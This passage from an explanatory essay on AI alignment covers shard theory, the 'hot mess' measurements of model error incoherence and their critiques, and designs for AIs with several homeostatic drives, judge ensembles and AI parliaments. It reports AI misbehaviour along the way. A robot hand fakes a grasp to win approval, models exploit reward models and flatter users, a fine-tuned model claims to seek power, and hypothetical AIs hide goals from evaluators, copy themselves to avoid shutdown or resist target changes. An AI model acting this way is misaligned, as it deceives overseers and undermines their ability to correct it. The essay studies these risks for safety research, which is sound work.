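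### What twins can and can't show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory is close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. He cited many studies of twins and adopted children. One review covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and listed studies that found moral intuitions, religiosity and taste in partners to be partly heritable. The family people grew up in usually made surprisingly little difference.

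The heritability of a trait is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

$$h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P}$$

$V_P$ is the variance of the trait in some population, and $V_A$ is the part of it that comes from the added-up effects of gene variants. Heritability depends on the population, and it doesn't measure how genes produce their effects. For example, genes are why people have two legs, but most people with fewer lost one to an accident or disease, so the heritability of leg number is low. Conversely, a trait can be highly heritable without any gene that specifies it. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability. Some people may inherit brains that learn algebra more easily, although nobody thinks evolution built a circuit for it.

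Pope and Turner replied that they had never meant to defend a blank slate, and that they roughly guessed most traits were half genetic and half environmental. They were arguing about how genes influence values. Genes that make sugar more rewarding will produce more people with a sweet tooth, without building in the thought "I want that ice cream". When Filan asked how this could explain a trait like religiosity, Pope called it one of the harder cases. He suggested, though nobody has shown this, that genes might affect how rewarding awe feels, and that people who find it more rewarding might become religious more often.

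Some of Miller's best evidence is that the influence of genes often grows with age, whereas one might expect it to fade if genes only set up a few rewards and experience did the rest. The heritability of intelligence is about 20% in infancy and about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven. Byrnes was not surprised, and explained why with an imagined girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her but who never hears of them in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across the ideas that suit her. He added that the rewards themselves change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

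Miller also cited brain scans showing genetic influence on the wiring of the entire cortex. Byrnes answered that only the local wiring has to start out random. Engineers building an image-recognition network decide beforehand which layers will connect to which, and the network still has to learn everything about images. Miller's evidence therefore counts against a crude version of the theory, in which genes supply a few identical rewards and then stop mattering, but not against a version in which genes tune the rewards and the learning throughout life.

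Miller also complained that shard theorists ask what genes can build but rarely ask what problem a value evolved to solve, and these replies do not address that. Evolutionary psychologists have long argued that the genome can leave out anything a child is sure to encounter. It doesn't have to specify how objects fall, for example, because every child will see them fall. A trait can therefore be both learned and shaped by evolution. If kindness is such a trait, it may depend on rewards that evolved to work with parents and playmates, and copying the general learning method would not be enough to reproduce it.

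### Old circuits and new ones

Animals had hunger, fear and ways of keeping warm long before they had a large cortex, whereas Turner's argument makes the genome's task look like finding a concept in a finished brain. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explained how evolution might have used these older systems in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024). Simple animals already had circuits that kept the body in a good state, partly through chemicals in the blood. When a more general learning system evolved, the easiest step was to connect it to the old circuits and let it learn to predict their signals.

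Kulveit's account draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain uses the same machinery to predict what it will sense and to act. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, but isn't, can give up the expectation or pick up the cup. A few expectations are fixed. If the body gets cold, the brain keeps expecting a normal temperature, so the person acts to warm up. The person also learns that people wear sweaters when it is 10 degrees outside. This expectation then works like a goal, and the person picks up a sweater on the way out. DNA has no room for instructions about sweaters or careers, but it probably has enough for warmth, food, sex and perhaps status. Kulveit presents this as a guess, and he notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether prediction and action use the same machinery.

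This would make it easier for genes to influence learned values, because the learned concepts would be tied to the body from the start. Turner accepted that his essay should have said more about the older circuits, but he still asked for evidence that those circuits give genes access to abstract ideas. His request is fair, because explaining how a person comes to want something physical, like a sweater, does not explain how they come to want something abstract, like justice.

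In a review on the forum where the 2022 essay appeared, Kulveit judged that most of its claims were roughly true but that almost none of the true ones were original. He thought most of them were already in work on predictive processing and on minds made up of several agents, and that the new names made this older work harder to find. He told Filan much the same about theories of language models, saying that people in AI alignment had often reinvented existing concepts and renamed them. This complaint is about credit, and the fact that several groups arrived at the same ideas makes them, if anything, more believable.

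Byrnes has a strong claim to have come first, since Pope and Turner took much of their picture of the brain from him. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch and produces thoughts and plans. The steering system, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives. It can't interpret a thought about, say, a job interview, so Byrnes places a set of "thought assessors" between the two systems. These learn to predict from a thought what the steering system will soon detect, such as pain or a sweet taste, and the steering system uses their predictions to evaluate the thought. The circuit that learned to predict salt in the rats is an example of a thought assessor.

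Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Turner on some points. He prefers to call what people learn to want "desires", because "values" suggests something grander. He also objects to their calling the innate rewards crude. He guesses that describing those rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things. There can't be a gene for each, but genes that affect taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty help explain why he likes the river, though he would like it a little more if he had had his first kiss there.

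The number of lines matters for AI because a handful of simple rewards would be easy to copy, but thousands of lines that nobody has written down would not be. A few of those lines might determine whether a person is kind or cruel.

### Growing an AI's values

Pope told Filan that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through the same process as people, as far as possible. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a human copyist, but it leaves out the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Someone who doesn't know which features matter should repeat the process that made the painting, which may also reproduce features nobody thought to list. He offered this as an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about leaving boredom out of an AI's values. He wants to copy learning within a lifetime, and he thinks evolution is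 a poor comparison for AI training.

Pope is somewhat encouraged that human values stay similar when the learning process changes. Blind people receive very different information about the world, and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness, but their morals are much like everyone else's. According to Pope, people who lose half of their brain soon after birth also behave much like other people. These examples show that people can learn similar values with different senses or much less brain. But both groups still have human drives and usually grow up in human families, so the examples don't show what would happen with different rewards. An AI has no such drives or upbringing unless somebody supplies a substitute.

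Pope describes a method in which developers label training text according to how good or bad the behaviour in it is. The model learns both kinds of behaviour, and developers can then use the label for good behaviour to get the kind they want. Pope compares this to the way genes use a learned link to salt. He also likes that the model gets feedback on behaviour throughout its main training, just as people receive rewards from birth and not only as adults.

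A sceptic on the forum thought that rewards would teach an AI to deceive. For example, a robot hand learning from human approval held itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to have picked the object up. Children try such tricks too, but the people around them are of similar intelligence and often catch them. Another reader doubted that kindness learned among equals would carry over to a being much more powerful than its teachers. A defender of shard theory replied that developers have an advantage no parent has, because they control everything an AI finds rewarding. Turner added that, if the theory is true, learning from rewards is the only process known to have produced values that humans can live with. Anyone who argues that it can't work for AI must therefore explain why it works for people.

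Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the effect of an upbringing depends on the brain that receives it. Shard theorists can accept this and reply that the relevant parts of the brain are its rewards and its way of learning, and that developers can choose both. But they would have to know what to choose. Byrnes, who has worked on the problem for years, says he still doesn't know what kind of innate reward would make one person more sympathetic to authoritarianism than another. He also says developers should reward an AI for doing the right thing for the right reasons, not just for behaving well. He thinks that someone who could read an AI's innermost thoughts and rewarded it only when they were good would probably end up with an AI that shared their aims. Parents can't read their children's thoughts, though, and the developers of the robot hand could see only what the camera showed.

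## The view that capable systems fail erratically, not single-mindedly

Yudkowsky, Soares and the shard theorists disagree about what goals an AI will develop. In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, asked whether an AI will pursue any goals consistently enough for them to matter. In the usual disaster scenario, a superintelligent machine takes over the world because it relentlessly pursues a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that such a machine would have to be far more consistent than any human. People seem to be the most intelligent animals on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves.

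He turned this into the hypothesis that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. By "coherent" he means that one consistent set of goals explains what the agent does. He also expected this because language models that misbehave usually seem to do something ill-conceived rather than pursue some other clear goal, and a small change in the wording of the request can make them do something else. Finally, he thinks that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and that it gets harder to meet as the system grows more complex.

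If Sohl-Dickstein is right, AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like a coup. They should also be easier to foresee, because an incoherent AI would show its faults throughout its development, while a coherent one with slightly wrong goals might cooperate until the day it turned on people. He allowed that very intelligent agents might use their intelligence to become more coherent, as some theoretical arguments predict.

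### Sixty entities in order

To test the hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances, all of whom had a PhD or were working towards one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also helped with the listing, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each person.

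Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent by the other group. The raters also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, because extra intelligence only survives in a species if its members use it to increase their fitness. Marcus blames evolution for the mind's clumsiness, but on this account it would make minds more coherent in a way that AI training does not.

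Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and its main weakness is the question about coherence. He asked how well a single fixed goal could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess that undermines itself. A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* observed that the first two phrasings suggest something with a simple, well-defined aim, while the third is about whether an agent's parts work together. A thermostat scores much higher than Google on the first two. But a person who skilfully pursues many unrelated projects isn't undermining himself, unlike someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution. The survey may therefore show only that more intelligent agents want more complicated things.

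The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, as one would expect if they interpreted the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also wondered whether people simply understand fewer of a crow's actions than of a sea anemone's. Another reader noticed a separate problem with the list of organisations. An organisation can become well known for being clever or for being single-minded, and one that is neither will not come to mind. The two qualities will therefore tend to look opposed among the organisations people think of, even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

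### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the consistent part. If a model answers a question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias. Variance is the part that comes from the model's answers differing from one another. The two parts add up to the total error, and the main measure is the share that comes from variance:

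$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

For a set of questions, the team added up the variances and divided the total by the sum of the errors. The resulting score is 0 if all of a model's errors are consistent and 1 if none are.

Because error incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error, it can rise even when a system improves on both bias and variance. Suppose system A has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.02. Its total error is 0.10 and its error incoherence is 0.2. System B has a squared bias of 0.005 and a variance of 0.015, so its total error is lower, at 0.02, but its error incoherence is 0.75.

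In the coding tasks, an automatic test either passes or fails a model's code. If the code passes in a share $p$ of attempts, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error incoherence on a single test is the variance divided by the error, which is $p$, the pass rate. A model that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9, and one that always fails scores 0. Over many tests, a high score means that most of the failures are on tests the model usually passes.

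### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, so the models they tested are well behind today's. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes whose weights anyone can download. The tasks were answering science questions (a benchmark called GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off, and fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench). The team collected at least 30 attempts at nearly every task.

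The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote out before answering, or by how many actions it took. On all of these tasks, error incoherence rose as the reasoning or the sequence of actions got longer. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

One commenter called the result obvious because questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder. Harder tasks produce more mistakes, but nobody expects them to produce more deliberate misbehaviour. However, the team also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but errors were much less consistent in the attempts with more reasoning. The question's difficulty can't explain that difference. This doesn't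 prove that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, though, because reasoning that is already muddled may run longer.

When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggested that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. This is practical for exam questions but often not for agents, because an action such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

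### Larger models and small imitators

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, but in Meta's Llama 3 models, errors on hard general-knowledge questions did not become less consistent as size increased.

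The team also ran an experiment in which they knew the goal exactly. They took a mathematical function shaped like a stretched bowl,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

where $x$ is a position given by four numbers, $b$ is the bottom of the bowl and $A$ sets its shape. An ordinary optimiser, a program that repeatedly steps downhill, produced 20,000 paths towards the bottom. The researchers then trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict each step from the current position, writing the numbers out digit by digit. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million weights, which is tiny by modern standards.

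After training, each network took 2,048 steps on its own from each of thousands of starting points. Each step began where the last had ended, so small errors could build up. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how scattered the end points were. Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

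The conclusion would matter a great deal if it applied to AI in general, because a system that learns the right goal before it becomes competent would be fairly safe. But the training paths all led to one correct goal, and nothing in the experiment rewarded a proxy for it. A small network that ended up in the wrong place had failed to copy the optimiser rather than learned a different goal.

### The criticism of February 2026

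RobertM (2026) raised this and several other objections in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the results appeared. His main complaint was that the paper gave "incoherence" a technical meaning and then drew conclusions that depended on the ordinary one. A model with almost no bias and a tiny variance would score close to 1 on incoherence, but nobody could infer from this that it would never pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

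RobertM also thought the paper emphasised the results that suited its thesis. According to its abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most of the experiments on size, coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. With Gemma 3, for example, error incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM was equally unimpressed by this argument. He replied, borrowing an answer from an AI model, that systems which write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction of possible systems. Training does not pick a system at random, and AI companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that pursue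 difficult tasks for a long time.

One of the researchers agreed with part of the criticism. The researcher wrote that the team had measured something like "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model's errors are alike from one attempt to the next. They had not measured how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team then revised the paper and its blog post. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* originally said that models become more "incoherent" as they reason for longer, and it now says that the models' failures become more incoherent.

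Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hastily written blog post but defended the research. He no longer relied on a general trend with model size, only on the finding that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues say their most robust result is that errors become less consistent as models reason and act for longer. Since more capable models will take on longer tasks, Sohl-Dickstein still expects their failures to be mostly inconsistent. He considers this better than consistent failure, because a model's unintended goals would then differ between its copies and change over time. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence.

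David Johnston, a commenter, offered a more modest defence. Yudkowsky's view predicts that a powerful planning ability will end up serving the wrong goal. A system like that should fail consistently, because it would know the best route to its goal and keep taking it. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that counts somewhat against the prediction. Johnston called this evidence extremely weak, and RobertM doubted that it was evidence at all, because an AI hiding its goals could behave well while researchers measured it, and its few visible mistakes might look random.

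### Measuring the same answers again

A more technical problem emerged in October 2026, when Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-examined the team's data. When a model picks one option per attempt on a multiple-choice question, error incoherence is approximately

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g},$$

where $p_m$ is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and $p_g$ is the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is the correct one, the two shares are equal and the score is 1, however rarely the model slips. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on some made-up sets of nine answers to show the effect.

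| How the nine answers fell | Error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three on one wrong option and two on another | 0.997 |
| Three on each of the three options | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, higher than a model that spreads its answers evenly. As models improve, the correct answer becomes their most common answer on more questions, which pushes the score towards 1. Graham and colleagues argue that this alone could produce the reported rise in incoherence with model size.

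They also applied four other measures to the same answers, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Larger models were more consistent in the everyday sense. Hägele and colleagues agree that variance falls as models grow, and they were asking what the remaining errors look like, so the contradiction is less direct than it seems. But the finding removes most of the support for saying that intelligence makes a model less coherent.

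The finding about length is better supported. The flaw makes scores rise when accuracy rises, but scores also rose on the questions that took more reasoning, where accuracy fell. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* is more critical of the experiments it discusses, arguing that a hypothesis unrelated to the models themselves would explain the results equally well.

### From errors to goals

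None of these measurements shows what a model's goals are. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a bias, but probably because of a false belief about chemistry rather than a plan. Conversely, an AI's actions could vary a great deal while its goal stayed the same. An AI with the goal of avoiding being switched off, for example, might plead with its operators on one occasion and copy itself to another computer on the next.

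Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs a known right answer, so it is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. Bias, or consistent failure, can come from a model missing its training target or from the target itself being wrong. Greater ability should reduce the first kind, but they warn that it would only make a model better at hitting a wrong target, such as flattery if raters reward it. They therefore want more research on badly chosen rewards, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about proxies better than the phrase "hot mess" suggests.

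Graham and colleagues came closer to the question of goals by asking models about themselves and their values. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, choosing clear questions with high stakes or an obviously good answer, which a coherent model should answer consistently. Another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. This shows that the models are consistent on matters their training probably covered, but it doesn't show that they have a single goal.

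Models that researchers deliberately trained on a narrow bad habit were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code gave the equivalent of about 2.4 different positions per question. When asked about unintended goals, it said in one answer that it sought maximum power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Other researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with harmful goals, but this one looks more like Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess than like a schemer. It had also become worse at school mathematics, so the training may have damaged it in ways that a more natural route to bad goals would not. Graham and colleagues also tested two models that had learned a political slant. When they mixed ordinary examples into the training, the models' answers became as consistent as the original model's.

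Agents that work for a long time can also be inconsistent within a single run. In *MerchantBench* (2026), which tests how well agents manage an online shop, some agents gradually stopped tending the shop and did not follow up on their own earlier decisions. Human operators did far better. This resembles the fear that an AI will drift off task partway through a job, a failure that repeated short questions could never reveal. Task difficulty alone may matter less. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the leading agents were about as consistent on hard tasks as on easy ones, while some open models became more consistent on hard tasks and others less.

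Even a very erratic agent can be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein himself noted that an agent's effective ability is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a raw ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective ability of 8, while one with a raw ability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective ability of 30. One reader of his blog post pointed out that people, who may be far less coherent than amoebas, still kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down the drain.

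## The view that AI should be given several competing drives

Some researchers want to copy one part of the human kludge by giving AI systems several competing drives. Hunger rarely takes over an animal's life, because thirst, tiredness and fear keep interrupting. Several drives might likewise keep an AI from pursuing any one goal without limit, whereas an AI that maximises a single quantity has no reason to stop. They might also help an AI adapt to a changing world. So far, experiments give more support to the idea that several drives make an AI adaptable than to the idea that they make it safe.

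### Enough of each thing

Animals keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow ranges, which biologists call homeostasis. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that an AI's goals should work the same way. Each goal would have a target, and the agent would be penalized for exceeding it as well as for falling short. An AI with the goal of making 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop. An AI with several goals also couldn't make up for neglecting one by overdoing another, just as eating twice as much doesn't help someone who has nothing to drink.

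A simple formula for this is

$$\text{score} = -\sum_i w_i\,(h_i - h_i^*)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the current level of need $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set-point and $w_i$ is its importance. Suppose food and water count equally and are both 3 units too low, so the score is $-(9+9) = -18$. Six units of food and no water leave the score at $-18$, because the agent now has 3 units too much food. Three units of each bring it up to 0. An agent that simply added up everything it consumed would see no difference between the two meals.

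This agent still maximises a single number, although that number has a peak. A more radical version of the proposal also changes the agent's goal structure by assigning each need to a separate part of the agent.

### Eating, drinking or resting

In reinforcement learning, an agent often learns an action value for each thing it could do, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards usually counting for less. A designer can combine all the needs into one reward and train one network on it, or give each need its own module that learns action values from rewards for that need alone. With separate modules, the needs conflict only when the agent has to act, because it has only one body.

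Suppose an agent with a food module and a water module can eat, drink or rest.

| | Eat | Drink | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Water module | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongest bid | 8 | 8 | 5 |

If the agent adds up the values, it rests. If the strongest bid wins, it eats or drinks, with some rule to break the tie. Resting may be a mistake, because the food module might value rest at 5 on the assumption that the agent will eat straight afterwards, while the water module assumes it will drink. The agent can't do both at once, and if the same numbers come up at the next step, it will go on resting while both needs get worse.

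Designers can also let the agent learn which module should control its behaviour in each situation. In *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys describes a controller that learns this from experience. The agent then takes the action that the chosen module ranks highest, without compromising between modules. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain compares its needs on a common scale.

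### Four needs on a grid

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a modular agent with a single-network agent in a small simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent could see only the squares next to it and its four internal levels, one for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a set-point of 5 and fell slightly at every step. Staying at one resource restored its level while the other three fell. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

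The single network earned a reward whenever it reduced its total drive,

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (5 - h_i)^4}.$$

The modular agent had four smaller networks with about as many weights in total as the single network. Each module earned a reward for bringing its own level closer to 5, and the agent added up the modules' action values. The researchers had tuned an important setting, how much future rewards count, to suit the single network, so the comparison did not favour the modules in that respect.

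Learning agents usually explore by acting at random at first. The single network did better when this period was longer, and the researchers tested periods of up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with only about 1% of its actions random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules help one another explore. When thirst determines where the agent goes, the agent visits places the food module would not have chosen, and the food module learns from those visits. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, while the single network overshot at first.

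At step 15,000 the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, a value that neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Some of this difference may come from the reward formula rather than from the modules. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its set-point, and the fourth power of 15 is 50,625, which is far larger than the other terms under the square root. If the other levels are at their set-points, raising one level from 3 to 4 earns the single network a reward of 3. With another level stuck at 20, the same improvement earns about 0.03. Each module had a separate score, so its rewards did not shrink in this way. A single network with a different formula might have performed better.

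The team's later PNAS paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also explored without outside help, adapted well in a wider variety of environments, and kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew.

Modules can also learn badly when most of their experience comes from decisions that other modules made, a problem that Jang and Kim (2025) discuss as the "curse of diversity" in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*. They combined five variants of one learning algorithm and let each learn mainly from its own experience. The system gave more weight to whichever variant had recently made the smallest prediction errors. On 26 Atari games whose conditions changed every 200,000 steps, it had a win rate of 50.5%, against 22.6% for the next best system. But the five variants all had the same goal,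 so the system combined different methods, not competing drives.

### Language models with two targets

An AI that knows about several goals may still fail to balance them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks of 100 steps each, and each model attempted each task ten times. In one task, the model had to keep a single level near its target despite random ups and downs. It earned a point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than 10 units off target, it lost ten points for every unit of that distance. Both models largely succeeded.

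When the task had two independent levels, runs often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept raising one until it was more than 200 too high. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 units each step, with a few interruptions, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. In a single step near the end, it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess. Meanwhile, it kept the other level within a few units of its target.

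In a third task, models had ten units per step to divide between two goals, with diminishing returns on each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided the units fairly evenly, but by step 11 it was giving all ten to the same goal, and it continued to do so until the end. Reminding the models to balance the goals helped but did not stop the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate what can go wrong and did not report how often it happened. Some runs went well throughout. In the failures, though, the models pushed one number in one direction for dozens of steps, which does not look like the scattered mistakes a hot mess would make.

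The cause is uncertain. The models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. Or developers may add up the training rewards for different goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so that a very high score on one makes up for a low score on another. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on rewards that level off or fall once a goal has been met.

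### Judges that share a mistake

Using several scorers might also protect an AI's training from errors in its rewards. A reward model is trained to imitate human raters, but it makes mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit, which researchers call reward hacking. If engineers average the scores of several reward models, a bad answer needs mistakenly high scores from more than one of them to get a high average. These models all score the same thing, whereas hunger and thirst track different needs, but they are a good test of whether imperfect scorers can compensate for one another's errors.

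Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model scored the pick higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when five models with the same initial training had chosen it, and 90% when the five had separate initial training.

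Even those five reward models shared some biases. When the researchers used them to train an assistant, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human raters' examples. A model trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long as before. Averaging the scores could not correct these biases, because every reward model scored lists and long summaries highly.

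Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how much a panel of judges is worth:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Here $J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Four judges count as four independent judges if their errors are unrelated, and as one if their errors are identical. In the tests, four real judges counted as about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

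They also had five judges choose among 32 answers that a weak model had written to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The panel picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single judge did on average. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. More complicated ways of combining the judges' scores did not reliably pick better answers than a plain average.

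Disagreement between judges can help engineers notice some errors, but Afrin and Shihab proved that it cannot reveal an error all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be for a better answer. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as the known solution to a problem. Shared errors are harder to avoid when engineers try to save money. Some newer designs do this by having several scorers share most of one network, according to *UMM-RM* (2025), and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, combining judges helped less when they had shared training.

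### A parliament of AIs

The philosophers Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose using several AI systems to guard against a sudden change of values. They are concerned with arguments that people have no good reason to hold their values, because evolution gave people whatever values helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. A capable AI might accept such an argument and drop the values its developers had trained into it. Hiding the argument from the AI probably wouldn't work for long.

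In one proposal, a parliament of AIs with different outlooks votes on what to do. No member can act alone, and the parliament acts only if enough members agree. An argument that persuades one member may not persuade another, so when the parliament makes a mistake, it should usually be a failure to act, which people can correct later.

Dale and Saad suggest a small test with three copies of GPT-4. One would reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The experimenters would show them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The three copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the person was imaginary. If killing required a unanimous vote, one vote against it would be enough to pass the test.

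This gives more protection if the members make different mistakes. If each of three members accepts 10% of bad arguments, independently of the others, all three will accept only one bad argument in a thousand. But if they share a flaw that makes them all accept 5% of bad arguments, adding more members with the same flaw won't bring the rate below 5%. Three copies of GPT-4 have the same training, so giving them different instructions may not be enough to make their mistakes independent.

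Dale and Saad recognise the danger of groupthink and collusion, and suggest having the members reason and vote separately, although a debate might be easier for human overseers to follow. They also accept that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, for example when driving on a motorway. A large parliament that had to be unanimous might hardly ever act, and companies would then probably choose something less safe.

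### Loud modules and wrong targets

The rule that combines several drives can fail even if the drives themselves are fine. Suppose the food module's values in the earlier example all double, to 16, 2 and 10. The sums become 17 for eating, 10 for drinking and 15 for resting, so the agent eats. It would also eat if it followed the highest single value instead of the sums. Training alone might cause this problem by leaving one module with larger numbers than another. Outsiders might also exploit an agent whose combined drives lead to inconsistent choices, but even a consistent rule can favour the module with the largest numbers.

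Weighing values against one another is risky if some of them are supposed to be firm limits. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a system that treats such limits as weights will trade them away, as when a model flatters a user instead of correcting a mistake. Designers could rank a rule such as "don't kill people" above everything else, but Pihlakas warns that strict ranking can lead to extreme losses in lower-ranked values. He adds that an agent may devote all its attention to a goal it can never meet, so someone has to decide when it should give up.

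Finally, an agent can balance its drives well and still maintain the wrong targets. Dulberg and colleagues chose the set-points in their experiment, and their single network reliably came close to each one they tried. It would presumably have learned to maintain a harmful set-point just as well. The modular agent's resistance to disturbances would then be a disadvantage, because it would keep the agent near the harmful set-point.

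Pihlakas hopes that homeostatic agents would let people correct their targets, because an agent that has enough of everything has little reason to prevent a change. This is plausible for an agent that considers only its present state. But an agent that plans ahead and judges the future by its present targets would have a reason to resist, because it would expect new targets to lead it away from what it now wants. Pihlakas thinks homeostatic agents should avoid planning indefinitely far ahead, and accepts that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

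## Is the human brain really a patchwork?

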